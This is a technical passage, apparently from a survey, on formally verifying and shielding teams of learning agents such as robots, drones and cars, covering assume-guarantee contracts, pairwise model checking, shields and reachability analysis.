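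### Averages over large teams

For very large teams, a mean-field approximation replaces the individual agents with the proportion of agents in each state. The model's size then no longer depends on the number of agents, but the result is only approximate for a finite team. If $n$ agents independently choose a corridor with probability $p$, the proportion that choose it has a standard deviation of

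$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

To halve this error, the team has to be four times as large.

Suppose each robot chooses between two corridors with equal probability, and the first corridor blocks if more than 60% of them choose it. The mean-field model puts exactly half the robots in each corridor, so it never predicts a blockage. With ten robots, the true probability of a blockage is about 17%. It falls to about 1.8% with 100 robots and to less than one in a billion with 1,000. A mean-field result is therefore a proof for a particular team only if it comes with a bound on the error at that team size. It is also unsuitable for properties about individual robots, because a collision between two robots in a team of 1,000 barely changes the proportions.

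## Can a team be verified one agent or one pair at a time?

Abstraction shrinks the model of the whole team. A verifier can also try to check each robot separately and derive the team's safety from the results, without building the team model. Whether this works depends on what the separate checks prove.

A natural rule for the junction is "enter only if the junction is empty". Suppose a verifier proves that each robot's network follows this rule for every possible observation. The robots can still collide without breaking the rule, because if they arrive together, both find the junction empty and enter.

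If B also has a second rule, "wait whenever A is present", the robots never collide, as long as each always detects the other. When A is already in the junction, B waits. When B is already in it, A's rule keeps A out. When they arrive together, B waits. The proof needs only these three cases and a check of each network.

### Assumptions and guarantees

This is a simple case of assume-guarantee reasoning. Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2010) describe its basic statement, written $\langle X \rangle\, M\, \langle G \rangle$. It means that any system that contains component $M$ and satisfies the assumption $X$ also satisfies the guarantee $G$. For two components, the proof rule is

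$$\frac{\langle \text{true} \rangle\, M_1\, \langle X \rangle \qquad \langle X \rangle\, M_2\, \langle G \rangle}{\langle \text{true} \rangle\, M_1 \parallel M_2\, \langle G \rangle}.$$

If the two statements above the line hold, the one below it also holds. Here $M_1 \parallel M_2$ is the combined system, and "true" means that nothing is assumed. At the junction, $M_1$ is robot B, $X$ is "B waits whenever A is present", $M_2$ is robot A, and $G$ is "no collision".

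Three components with 1,000 states each have up to a billion joint states, but checking them separately covers only a few thousand, multiplied by the size of the assumptions. The assumptions therefore have to be small. An assumption that described everything B does would be as large as B. *Assume-Guarantee Abstraction Refinement for Probabilistic Systems* (2012) calls finding small enough assumptions the main challenge in automating the method.

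Assumptions and guarantees can also be probabilistic. *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen, 2026) gives the example of a sender, a channel and a receiver. The sender's messages collide with probability below 0.1. If that holds, the channel broadcasts the message with probability at least 0.8. If the channel meets that bound, the receiver gets the message with probability at least 0.7. The whole system therefore delivers the message with probability at least 0.7, and no single check has to include all three parts.

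To check the receiver, a model checker must search for a way of resolving the remaining choices that satisfies the assumption but breaks the guarantee. Handling these two probability limits at once is called multi-objective model checking. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2013), in *Compositional Probabilistic Verification through Multi-Objective Model Checking*, implemented such assume-guarantee rules as an extension of PRISM.

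An attempt can fail even when the system is safe, either because the assumption was too weak or because no assumption of the permitted form is enough. Mertens and colleagues note that a suitable assumption always exists if assumptions can be models instead of formulas. In the worst case, that model is the other component itself, so splitting the verification saves no work.

### Circular assumptions

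Assumptions can also be circular. Suppose a verifier proves that robot A waits if robot B waits, and that B waits if A waits. This doesn't prove that both always wait, because two robots that always go also satisfy both statements. Each statement is true whenever its assumption is false.

One way to avoid this is to put the agents in order, so that each relies only on agents earlier in the order. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) uses such an order to construct shields for a line of cars, each of which must stay less than 200 metres behind the next without hitting it. A car in the middle can guarantee this only if it may assume that the car behind will never hit it, because a crash leaves both cars damaged and out of control. The last car has no car behind it, so it needs no such assumption. Its guarantee then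 justifies the assumption made by the car in front of it, and so on up the line.

Circular assumptions can also be valid if each one refers only to earlier steps. Suppose each robot keeps its promise at every step as long as the other has kept its promise at all earlier steps. If either robot ever broke a promise, then at the first violation all earlier promises would have been kept, so that robot would have kept its promise too, which is a contradiction. This argument works for safety properties, where a violation happens at a definite moment. It does not work for "A eventually crosses if B does" and "B eventually crosses if A does", because both statements hold when the robots wait forever, so they don't prove that either robot crosses.

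*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) allows circular assumptions by checking all the promises together. Its introductory example is essentially the junction, with two agents that each choose 0 or 1 and are unsafe only if both choose 1. If neither may rely on the other, both have to choose 0. If agent 2 promises always to choose 0, agent 1 can choose freely.

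A set of promises must meet two conditions. Together, the promises must imply the team's safety property. The agents must also be able to keep them from the start: each agent must always have at least one allowed action, and every combination of allowed actions must lead to a state where this is true again. Adalat and colleagues check the second condition on the joint states of the environment, combined with a small tracker for each promise. Their method is sound, but it loses much of the reduction in computation that makes assume-guarantee reasoning attractive, unless an abstraction has already made the environment small.

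### Replacing one agent

An assumption and a guarantee together form a contract. Contracts are useful for teams that keep changing, because a proof based on them depends only on their terms. If an operator retrains B, the verifier only has to check that the new B still meets B's contract.

The trained B from the original pair goes once in a thousand meetings, so it doesn't satisfy the contract "wait whenever A is present". It does satisfy a weaker contract that its probability of going is at most 0.001, which is enough for the 1% limit. The verifier can reject the retrained B without looking at A, and if the operator retrains A instead, nothing needs to be rechecked.

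The check has to cover every situation the assumption allows. If a verifier examined B only in the states it reached with the old A, a new A might lead B into states that nobody has checked. A contract therefore often requires more of an agent than the current team needs.

In *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams*, Klukas and Neary (2026) develop contracts for teams that divide a task into subtasks. In one example, agents that move like a chess king, knight and rook press plates to open gates so the king can reach a throne. The contract for each subtask sets a time limit and a minimum probability of success, and any agent that meets both can take on the subtask. Klukas and Neary prove that if two components meet their contracts, their combination meets the combined contract.

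The success probability in a contract is the lowest over all states in which the subtask could begin. Multiplying the probabilities of successive subtasks therefore gives a lower bound on the probability that they all succeed, even if the way one ends affects how hard the next one is. If five successive subtasks each have a success probability of at least 0.99, all five succeed with probability at least $0.99^5 \approx 0.951$.

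The theory applies only if one subtask runs at a time and the agents not involved in it can idle without affecting it. In the chess example, agents can share a cell, so they don't block each other. The junction violates the second condition, because a robot that idles in the middle of it blocks the other.

The success probabilities in the experiments are also estimates. After each round of training, Klukas and Neary test a policy in 128 runs, and they state that the results are not certified worst-case values. Even 128 successes out of 128 are compatible with a failure probability as high as 2.3% at 95% confidence. If each of five subtasks failed that often, the team would fail in about 11% of runs. The final teams completed the task in every test on three benchmarks, so the estimates seem to have been good enough for training, but the proof about combining contracts takes these unproved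 estimates as its inputs.

### When separate checks are enough

Contracts give each agent its own obligation. Marzari and colleagues suggest a simpler definition for cooperative teams. The team violates the property if at least one agent's network would choose a forbidden action given its current observation and some memory the agent could really have. According to the survey, safety then depends on the worst-performing agent, and verifiers can analyse the agents in parallel "without added conservatism". The survey leaves open when such checks are enough to establish that the team is safe.

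For a single joint decision, separate checks are exact if each agent has its own list of allowed actions and the safe joint actions are all the combinations from those lists. Such lists exist if exchanging one agent's action between any two safe joint actions always gives safe results. A speed limit passes this test. The junction fails it, because "A goes, B waits" and "A waits, B goes" are both safe, but exchanging B's actions gives "both go".

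The survey's definition forbids the same outputs for every agent, so it does not work for the junction. If "go" is forbidden, A fails the check even when B never goes and the pair is safe. If "go" is allowed, two robots that always crash will pass the check. Giving each robot its own list solves the problem. A may do anything and B must wait, which is the contract from the start of this section. Such lists are sufficient for safety but not necessary, because a pair that safely takes turns would fail the check unless the lists changed from one meeting to the next.

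The same reasoning applies to whole runs. "Every robot stays out of the charging area" is a separate requirement for each robot, so separate proofs are enough. "At least one drone always watches the entrance" can't be split up this way, because one drone may leave if another takes over. A designer can assign the job to a particular drone and verify only that one, but then the drones can't take turns.

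Even for suitable properties, the checks may not be fully independent, because an agent's possible memories depend on what its partners do.

Probability limits need more care because the agents' risks can add up to more than the risk of the worst-performing agent. Suppose each of ten robots has a 0.5% chance of breaking its speed limit during a run. Each robot meets a 1% limit on that risk, but the chance that at least one of them speeds may be as high as 5%.

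### Checking pairs of drones

Collisions involve two agents, so a verifier can try to check every pair. The union bound then gives a limit for the team:

$$\Pr(\text{any collision}) \le \sum_{i<j} \Pr(i \text{ and } j \text{ collide}).$$

This holds even if the collisions are not independent. It doesn't help with properties that involve more than two agents at once. If a bridge can carry two robots but not three, every pair is safe on it, but the team may still bring it down. A verifier also can't ignore the rest of the team when checking a pair, since two drones may collide only because a third has made them change course.

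Farooq and Iqbal use this approach for their teams of five to seven simulated drones. The drones have 200 steps to find three stationary targets on a 20 by 20 grid. At each step, a drone stays where it is or moves to a neighbouring cell, and it can send one of 128 messages to drones up to eight cells away. Its position, velocity and message alone have

$$400 \times 9 \times 128 = 460{,}800$$

combinations, so five drones have about $2 \times 10^{28}$.

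Distillation means training a simple model to imitate a network. VIPER distils a single agent's policy into a decision tree, and MAVIPER extends this to several agents, coordinating the distillation across them. Farooq and Iqbal build on both methods by adding the messages between drones and connecting the trees to a model checker.

They first recorded 100,000 decisions from 1,000 runs and fitted a tree to each drone's policy. With only the drone's raw observations as input, the trees chose the same action as the networks in 78.2% of held-out cases. With 50 features designed for the task, such as the distance to the nearest target and the messages received, agreement rose to 97.9%. These trees are simple for a computer to check, but with about 1,800 internal nodes each, they are not easy to read.

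A program then translates the trees into PRISM's language and rewrites every test in whole numbers. For example, "distance at most 3.5" becomes "squared distance at most 12". Each leaf of a tree has one action, but the network doesn't always choose it in the situations the leaf covers. The model therefore takes the leaf's action with a probability measured on held-out data (94% on average) and otherwise picks another action at random.

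PRISM checks for collisions one pair at a time, so five drones need 10 models and seven need 21. The full set of checks took 52 minutes for five drones and 3 hours 46 minutes for seven. Properties that depend on communication need larger groups, because a message may pass through several drones.

Five drones satisfied 16 of the 18 properties, including all five safety limits. The table compares some of the results with simulations of the original networks.

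| Property | Required | Trees, model checker | Networks, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any collision | at most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| A drone crosses the boundary | at most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Minimum separation always kept | at least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| At least one target captured | at least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| All targets captured in 200 steps | at least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| Coordinated capture | at least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% |

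The other failure concerned whether the drones take on different roles, which they did with probability 68.8% instead of the required 75%.

One of the 16 successes is hard to reconcile with the failure in the table. The drones supposedly have at least a 70% chance of capturing at least three targets, but only a 43.8% chance of capturing all of them. There are only three targets, and both properties cover the same 200 steps, so the two probabilities should be equal.

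The choice of communication system also affected verification. Farooq and Iqbal tested two kinds of drones that send continuous messages, and had to sort the messages into 128 groups before PRISM could use them. These drones were almost as good at the task, but their trees agreed with the networks in only about 85% of cases, and verification took roughly three times as long.

### Does the 1% limit hold?

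The weak point is the model of the neighbouring drones, which Farooq and Iqbal estimated from 1,000 simulated runs. The model sorts each neighbour's situation by its region of the grid, its number of neighbours and its distance from them, then gives probabilities for what that neighbour does next. Some situations never came up in the runs, so their probabilities come from smoothing. Because all these probabilities are estimates, adding up results that rest on them does not produce a proven limit.

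Farooq and Iqbal try to bound the resulting error. When they used only half of the simulated runs, the collision probability changed by 0.08 percentage points. They take this as the largest possible error for each pair, multiply it by the 21 pairs in a team of seven, and get 1.68 points. This error alone is larger than 1%, although they write that it still leaves the total "well below the 1% safety threshold". Adding it to the estimate of 0.41% for seven drones gives 2.09%. Even for five drones, the errors from ten pairs would raise the estimate from 0.3% to 1.1%.

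These totals are probably too pessimistic. The 0.08-point change was in the figure for the whole team, so multiplying it by the number of pairs may count the same error many times. If the whole team's error is 0.08 points, seven drones stay below 0.5%. But halving the data once shows only how much one estimate moved, not the largest error the method could make.

The paper also describes a team of ten as "approaching" the 1% threshold, but 45 pairs at 0.03% each add up to 1.35%, which is already over it. At 0.03% per pair, the method can support a 1% limit for eight drones (0.84% in total) but not for nine (1.08%). For larger teams the answer is "unknown", because the union bound may overestimate the true probability.

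The other gap is between the trees and the networks. Farooq and Iqbal give a limit of the same form as the coupling bound, the number of steps times the rate of disagreement, and they acknowledge that it is useless here:

$$0.003 + 200 \times 0.021 \approx 4.2.$$

The formula also counts only one drone's disagreements. To keep the total for five drones below 1% by this argument, each tree would have to match its network in about 99.9993% of decisions.

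To address these problems, Farooq and Iqbal ran the simulations in the table. In 10,000 episodes with the original networks, they found collisions in 0.2%, plus or minus about 0.09 percentage points. The networks did better than the trees on all six properties in the table, so the results for the trees were conservative. For three drones, PRISM could also check the whole team at once, which gave a collision probability of 0.10%, compared with 0.12% from checking pairs. For seven drones, checking pairs gave 0.41% and simulation gave 0.38%.

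This is good evidence that the five drones meet the 1% limit when they start from random positions, as they did in training. But the evidence comes from the simulations, which would support the same conclusion without the trees. The model checker adds an explanation of the drones' behaviour that engineers can inspect, and it can calculate probabilities for rare events in the simplified model. Farooq and Iqbal say they do not claim provably conservative bounds.

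One of the two improvements they propose replaces each estimated probability with a 99% confidence interval and calculates the worst case within the intervals. They expect this to raise the collision figure for five drones to about 0.8%, still within the limit. The intervals would account for the limited number of simulated runs, but not for details that the neighbour model leaves out. The guarantee would also remain statistical.

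The other improvement is to use contracts, such as a guarantee that a drone sends a warning with probability at least 0.9 when another is within three cells. Mertens and colleagues show that the usual rules for contracts do not carry over directly to interval models when a verifier combines the models by the common shortcut of multiplying the ends of the intervals. They prove sound rules for a different way of combining the models, in which the uncertain probabilities may depend on everything that has happened so far.

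A stricter contract would make the estimates unnecessary. It would number the drones and extend the two rules from the junction: a drone may enter only an empty cell, and never one that a lower-numbered drone could enter in the same step. Suppose the drones start in different cells and two of them later share a cell for the first time. If one was already there, the other broke the first rule. If both have just arrived, the higher-numbered drone broke the second. A verifier can check both rules separately for each network, and if every network passes, the collision probability is zero for a team of any size.

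Drones can always obey these rules by staying in place, but they need to know where nearby drones are. Farooq and Iqbal list the number of neighbours among each drone's observations, but not the neighbours' positions, so drones would have to get these from messages. Drones with high numbers might also wait a long time in a crowded area. Networks trained only to maximise reward would probably break the rules in some situations, in which case they would need more training or a shield.

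## What can be guaranteed while the agents are still learning?

A network that is still learning may break a contract such as "wait whenever A is present" at any moment. A shield can enforce the contract by checking the agents' choices before they take effect and allowing only actions already proved to comply.

A shield also solves the problem of retraining. Retraining B raised the collision probability at the junction to about 40%. If a shield makes B wait whenever A is present, that probability is zero before, during and after retraining. The new B changes the transition probabilities $P^i$ that A faces, but the rules of the game, $P$, stay the same, and the shield's proof uses only those rules. The proof covers every sequence of actions the shield permits, so it holds for any policy the agents might learn, including the poor ones they try early in training.

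The shield has to stay on after training, though. Without it, the evidence for safety is only statistical, as it was in the tests by El Mqirmi and colleagues.

### From a property to a set of allowed actions

ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, extended shields from single learning agents to teams. They start from an LTL safety property and build the shield as follows:

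1. Turn the property into a finite automaton that follows a run step by step. For "no collision ever", the automaton has the states "no collision so far" and "collision", and once it enters "collision" it stays there.
2. Describe the environment with another automaton. It must include every outcome that a joint action could have, but it needs no probabilities or rewards.
3. Combine the two automata into a product. Each of its states records the situation in the environment and whether the team has violated the property.
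4. Treat the product as a game in which one player chooses the joint action for the whole team and the other picks any outcome the model allows. Find all the states from which the team can avoid a violation for ever.
5. In each of those states, allow every joint action that can only lead to another of them.

To solve the game, an algorithm starts with $W_0$, the set of all states without a violation. It then repeatedly removes states in which the team has no safe move:

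$$W_{k+1} = \{\, s \in W_k : \text{some joint action leads from } s \text{ only to states in } W_k \,\}.$$

When a round removes nothing, the remaining set $W$ is the winning region. Every state in $W$ has at least one allowed action, and no allowed action leads out of $W$. A team that starts in $W$ therefore never violates the property.

One round is often not enough, because a violation can become unavoidable before it happens. Suppose a car driving towards a cliff can reduce its speed by one at each step before it moves. With no free cells ahead and a speed of 2, it slows to 1 and goes over the edge, so the first round removes this state. With two free cells ahead and a speed of 3, the best it can do is slow to 2, which takes it to the state just removed. The second round therefore removes this state too, and the resulting shield makes the car brake earlier.

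*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer et al., 2024) distinguishes two ways to connect a shield to an agent. A pre-shield offers the agent only allowed actions, while a post-shield lets it choose freely and replaces unsafe choices. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues use a post-shield that changes as few agents' actions as possible. An agent receives a penalty when the shield changes its action, so the agents gradually learn to avoid unsafe choices.

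### One shield or two at the junction

At the junction, only "both go" leads to a collision. The winning region consists of all eleven collision-free states, and a central shield allows three of the four joint actions in each. But the shield needs both robots' choices before either moves.

Without communication, each robot needs its own shield with its own set of allowed actions. The robots choose independently, so every combination of allowed actions must be safe. If both sets contained "go", both robots could go at once, so one set must contain only "wait". This leaves at most two joint actions. For example, A may go or wait, and B must wait.

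Over ten meetings, the central shield permits $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ sequences of joint actions and the separate shields permit $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. Under the separate shields, B never crosses. A designer can avoid this by giving A the right of way at odd-numbered meetings and B at even-numbered ones, since both robots can count the meetings. But a fixed timetable can't take into account which robot is in more of a hurry.

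The share of safe joint actions that separate shields rule out depends on the property. If ten robots share a junction that only one may enter at a time, a central shield allows 11 joint actions and separate shields allow at most 2. If the junction is blocked only when all ten enter together, a central shield allows 1,023 and separate shields allow at most 512.

*Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) gives an algorithm that splits a central shield into separate ones. For each state, the algorithm starts with one safe joint action. It then tries to add each agent's other actions one at a time, and keeps an addition only if every new combination is safe. At the junction, it might start with "both wait", add "go" for A, and then reject "go" for B.

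The separate shields must also track the same state without observing the other agents' actions. For example, each agent might control one water valve and see only how much water flows through the others. Water does not always flow through an open valve, so an agent may be unable to tell whether another valve is open or closed. The algorithm therefore also rejects additions that would leave an agent's shield unable to determine the next state.

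Melcer and colleagues applied it to two robots on a grid with five actions each, which gives 25 joint actions. The central shield allowed an average of 23.30 joint actions per state, and the separate shields allowed 22.07. The separate shields ruled out only about 5% of the joint actions that the central shield allowed, compared with a third at the junction, probably because the robots are too far apart to collide in most states. When the robots are close, the separate shields are more restrictive.

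### What shields do to rewards

A shield takes away options, so it could reduce the reward. The usual alternative is to penalise collisions during training. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested this with two robots on four grid maps. When the robots learned independently, raising the penalty did not reliably prevent collisions, and on two maps it led the robots to give up on reaching their targets.

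Results were better with CQ-learning, a method in which agents take each other into account only where they conflict, but some collisions still occurred on every map. Adding a central shield eliminated them, and the reward rose on three maps and fell on the fourth, from 89.0 to 88.4. One possible reason for the improvement is that unsafe actions can make learning unstable.

Melcer and colleagues compared central shields, separate shields and no shield on the same maps. They found that neither kind of shield was consistently better and that the differences were generally within the statistical error. But decentralising a shield can noticeably reduce the reward. With random starting positions, separate shields reduced it from 88.4 to 80.3 on one map and from 78.1 to 73.1 on another, and both differences are larger than the reported errors would explain.

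In another task, two agents had momentum, so they could not stop immediately. They had to pass each other without colliding or drifting too far apart. When they could observe their relative position but not their speed, and started at random, agents without a shield committed an average of 115.7 violations in 100 test episodes and earned a reward of 33.2. Agents with separate shields committed none and earned 80.5. The shields calculated the speed from successive positions, but the agents' networks could not because they had no memory.

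Shields may help most during training, when agents explore at random. Melcer (2024) reports thousands of collisions in unshielded training on tasks like these, and none with shields.

### The joint state space returns

The game used to compute a shield has a state for every joint situation, so the number of states grows as it does in other kinds of verification. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute a central shield for more than two agents on their grid maps. Melcer and colleagues' shield for two robots had 71,130 states before simplification, and their shield for agents with momentum had 170,348. Splitting a central shield removes the need for communication, but it requires computing the central shield first.

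One way to reduce this computation is to give each part of the map its own shield. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues call these factored shields. A robot can cross from one area to another only if both shields allow the move, and otherwise it stays where it is. This works only if staying put is always safe, which is not true of a car at speed.

Factored shields made it possible to protect four agents in two navigation tasks. Over 20,000 training episodes, agents without shields collided about 207 times in one task and 14,419 times in the other. Agents with shields never collided, although they earned less reward in the second task. On one two-robot map, factored shields achieved a reward of 38.0, compared with 73.9 for a central shield, although the robots needed about the same number of steps. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues still describe the policies as similar in quality.

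Brorholt and colleagues object that factored shields help only if few agents ever meet in the same area. *Tackling Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Dynamic Shielding (Student Abstract)* describes a later design, in which shields merge when agents need to coordinate and split afterwards. According to Brorholt and colleagues, these dynamic shields look only a fixed number of steps ahead, so they do not guarantee safety forever. If the car's shield looked only one step ahead, it would let the car reach a speed of 3 with two free cells left, because the crash comes two steps later.

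Brorholt and colleagues avoid the joint model by computing a shield for each agent from what that agent observes. In their line of cars, each car observes its own speed, the speed of the car in front, and the gap between them, and relies on the car behind not to hit it. They also tried to compute a central shield for three cars, two of them controlled by agents, but the computation was less than 3% complete after 12 hours. When they reduced the maximum gap from 200 metres to 50, the central shield took 78 minutes and the separate shields took 3 seconds.

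Computing a shield for one car over the full 200 metres took 6.5 seconds. All the controlled cars have the same observations and the same task, so copies of this shield could protect nine cars behind an uncontrolled leader. Brorholt and colleagues also computed shields for ten units of a simulated chemical plant in less than a second. This speed depends on suitable assumptions, and they admit that finding them is "an art".

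Their shields also removed non-stationarity from the learning. Since no car could be hit from behind, the cars behind it had no effect on what it observed. Brorholt and colleagues therefore trained the cars from front to back, fixing each policy before training the next, so every car learned in a stationary environment.

The best policies trained this way had a cost of 26,435, where cost measures how far apart the cars drive. MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO, produced one unshielded policy with a cost of 16,854, but its cars drove so close together that they risked crashing. Many other MAPPO policies had costs above 100,000, mainly because of crash penalties. In the chemical plant, the shielded agents had the lowest cost, 172 compared with 291 for MAPPO.

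### Getting coordinated actions back

Adalat and colleagues check all the agents' promises together on a joint model. This takes more computation than using separate shields, but it allows some of the behaviour that separate shields rule out.

In one of their six benchmarks, two agents stand on plates to hold doors open while a third runs through to a goal. The runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. If the other two might leave their plates at any time, the runner can stay safe only by keeping out of the doorways. If their shields make them stay on the plates, the runner can go through. In three of the six benchmarks, including this one, ordinary separate shields could not enforce the chosen safety property.

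During training, an algorithm tries different sets of promises and increasingly selects those that bring the team a high reward. The agents stay safe because every set has already passed the check and the team switches only between episodes. In the benchmarks where ordinary separate shields were available, the contracts gave higher rewards than those shields and nearly matched a shielded policy that controls the whole team. Each result comes from three training runs.

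The joint model kept these experiments small, with no more than three agents. The car benchmark had two controlled cars, with speeds between 0 and 2 and gaps of up to 20, while Brorholt and colleagues handled nine cars with speeds from −10 to 20 metres per second and gaps of up to 200 metres. Finding useful promises also took a lot of searching. For the two cars, Adalat and colleagues considered 12,001 sets and could certify only 22.

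### Safe agents that get stuck

Early multi-agent shields assumed that all agents observe the same information. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024) set out to remove this assumption in *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments*. An agent that sees less has to allow for more possible situations. An action counts as safe only if it is safe in all of them, so the agent may have few options besides standing still.

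Yang and Yoshida (2026) measured this effect in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. In their method, a designer writes a short program that describes safe behaviour for the whole team, and a compiler turns it into a shield for each agent. Each shield keeps a list of the situations consistent with what its agent has observed, and the agents don't communicate.

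They compared two such programs. The cautious one allowed a joint action only if it was safe from every state the team might be in. The more permissive one distinguished between states that the agents could tell apart from their observations. In the table, two robots on a 4 by 4 grid with nine obstacles choose at random from their allowed actions.

| Shield | How far the robots see | Collided | Shield failed | All reached targets |
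|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.7% | 0% | 27.3% |
| Cautious | 2 cells | 0% | 0% | 5.1% |
| Permissive | 2 cells | 0% | 0% | 92.9% |
| Permissive | 1 cell | 0% | 0% | 90.6% |
| Permissive | Own cell only | 0% | 32.5% | 29.5% |

Under the cautious shield, the robots reached their targets less often than with no shield. The permissive shield did much better, but it sometimes could not find any set of actions it could guarantee to be safe. With three robots, this happened in 41.4% of runs when they saw one cell and in 2.2% when they saw two.

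The zeros in the collision column therefore don't guarantee permanent safety, since the proof no longer applies after a failure. Yang and Yoshida reduce this problem by using PRISM to calculate the highest probability of failure under any policy, so a designer can reject a shield before using it. They also count a collision only when two robots end up in the same cell, so two robots swapping places don't violate the property.

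Prescribing a sequence of positions can sometimes make up for missing information. In another example, each of two robots sees only its own cell, and the designer prescribes three safe joint positions in sequence. Both robots reach their targets, and PRISM confirms that the shield never fails and the robots never collide.

A shield can be unhelpful even when every agent sees everything, because two robots that wait at the junction forever satisfy $\Box\, \neg \mathit{collision}$. One remedy is to add a deadline to the property, for example that each robot must cross at least once in ten meetings. A deadline is missed at a definite moment, so this is still a safety property and the same construction works. The shield will then force a robot to cross when its deadline is near, but the model must record which robots have already crossed.

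The table summarises what each design requires. "No limit" means safety lasts as long as the model is correct and the shields stay on.

| Design | Model needed | What agents need while running | How long safety lasts | Most shielded agents tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | Whole team | Communication with a central shield | No limit | 2 |
| Factored | One area at a time | Communication with the shields of nearby areas | No limit | 4 |
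| Split from a central shield | Whole team | The same safety-relevant observations for all agents | No limit | 2 |
| Ordered assumptions | Each agent's own observations | Own observations | No limit | 10 |
| Local, partial observation | Whole team and what each agent sees | Own observations | Until the shield fails | 3 |
| Contracts | Whole team and its promises | Enough information to work out their own allowed actions | No limit | 3 |

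### When the model is wrong

Every shield depends on its model of the environment. Melcer and colleagues wrote several versions of their model that contained "subtle but serious bugs" before they had an accurate one, even though their tasks involved only two agents on a grid. They warn against relying too heavily on such models.

The main reply is that the model can be quite rough. It has to include every possible outcome but not its probability, so a wrong estimate of how often a robot slips makes no difference. It can also leave out whatever doesn't affect safety. Melcer and colleagues used a single shield for all four maps because their model included only the robots' relative positions, not the walls. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest that low-resolution satellite images might be enough to build a shield for a search-and-rescue team.

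Ignoring probabilities can also make a shield impossible even when the risk is acceptably small. Suppose the junction is icy, and a robot that tries to wait has a one-in-a-million chance of sliding into it. Every joint action can then lead to a collision, so no shield can rule out collisions. Yet if one robot goes and the other tries to wait at each of ten meetings, the collision probability is about one in 100,000, far below the 1% limit. Yang and Yoshida point to probabilistic shields, which restrict actions so that a property holds with a stated probability. Such a shield could handle the ice, but its guarantee would again depend on an accurate estimate of how often robots slide.

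In *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2025) learn a shield without a predefined model or safety specification. This makes shields available for tasks that are hard to model. But without a trusted model, no one can prove the shield correct, so the evidence for its safety has to come from testing.

### Agents without a shield

Shields protect a team against anything its members might learn, but they don't automatically protect it against outsiders. A designer can model an outsider as part of the environment, as Brorholt and colleagues do with the uncontrolled car at the front of the line. That car may brake or accelerate at random within known limits, and the car behind it keeps enough distance to stay safe whatever the front car does within those limits.

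This protection can greatly restrict what the shielded agents may do. If B has no shield and might enter the junction at any time, A has to wait whenever B is present. If an unshielded agent can cause a violation whatever the shielded agents do, no shield exists.

When an agent loses its shield, the effect depends on which other agents rely on that shield. Suppose robot A has the right of way at a junction and robot B must wait. If A's shield fails, the robots still can't collide, because B's shield keeps B out of the junction. If B's shield fails, A may drive into B while following its own shield's rules. In the line of cars, one unshielded follower could start a chain of crashes.

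## How far has exact verification of neural multi-agent policies got?

If a team's frozen networks were provably safe, the team would not need a shield. The proof has to cover the networks themselves, not decision trees that imitate them. A few methods attempt this for several agents at once. All of them aim to be sound, and some are also complete, which means that, given enough time, they settle every question they accept rather than returning "unknown". A method that is both sound and complete is exact.

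### What the existing tools cover

A table in the July 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues lists the main verification methods for learned policies. It gives each method's technique, the types of network it accepts, whether it checks single decisions or whole runs, and how strong its guarantee is. The table has no column for the number of agents and includes no methods for teams, although three methods for several neural agents had appeared by then. Only three of its entries cover whole runs, and two of those give probabilistic guarantees.

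Researchers can use shared test problems, such as the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, to compare tools that verify single decisions. The survey found no standard benchmarks for verifying whole runs, which it attributes to the difficulty of modelling the environment, its uncertainty and properties over time. Each of these methods therefore comes with its own test problems, so running times from different papers are weak evidence of which method is faster.

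Computing an exact answer can take a long time even for one decision by one network. One task in the survey's comparison was to find every input that makes an aircraft collision-avoidance network choose an unsafe output. The exact method took 6,352 seconds, while a method that found about 91% of those inputs, without including any safe ones, took 12.8 seconds.

### Working backwards from a collision

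Suppose a robot's neural network always steers it around a pillar, to the left from some starting points and to the right from others. Many tools for forward reachability analysis enclose the robot's possible positions in a convex set, which contains every point between any two of its points. A convex set that contains both routes around the pillar also contains the pillar, so the analysis cannot rule out a collision, even if no run comes near one.

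In *Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies*, Dong, Omidshafiei and Everett (2024) applied forward analysis to one agent that steers around a stationary one. Their analysis followed the style of Gates and colleagues, which merges the agents' controllers into one system. They concluded that forward analysis does not suit agents trained to avoid each other, especially when the agents are actually safe.

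The ReBAR method works backwards from collisions. It computes all the situations in which the networks' next actions lead to a collision. If each of these situations is already a collision, agents that start apart can never collide.

This is straightforward for a pillar, because the collision set stays in one place. Two moving agents can collide anywhere, so in map coordinates every position is a possible collision site, and the backward analysis would have to start from the whole map. ReBAR therefore uses the position of one agent relative to the other:

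$$p = p_B - p_A.$$

In these coordinates, the collision set $C$ is always the same small square around zero, wherever the agents are. The set of dangerous relative positions is

$$\mathcal{P}(C) = \{\, p_t : \text{some joint state with relative position } p_t \text{ leads to } p_{t+1} \in C \,\}.$$

This set may have a complicated shape, so ReBAR encloses it in a polygon. For each side of the polygon, a solver finds how far $\mathcal{P}(C)$ extends in one direction, using the equations of both networks as constraints. Each of these problems is a mixed-integer linear programme, which combines linear constraints with a yes-or-no variable for each ReLU unit that could be either active or inactive. If the polygon lies inside $C$, agents outside $C$ cannot enter it in one step. The same argument applies to every later step, as long as the agents stay within the region of states that the solver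 considered.

The method is sound but not complete, because the polygon may include safe positions. It also requires known linear dynamics and networks made of ReLU or similar units.

#### Two agents

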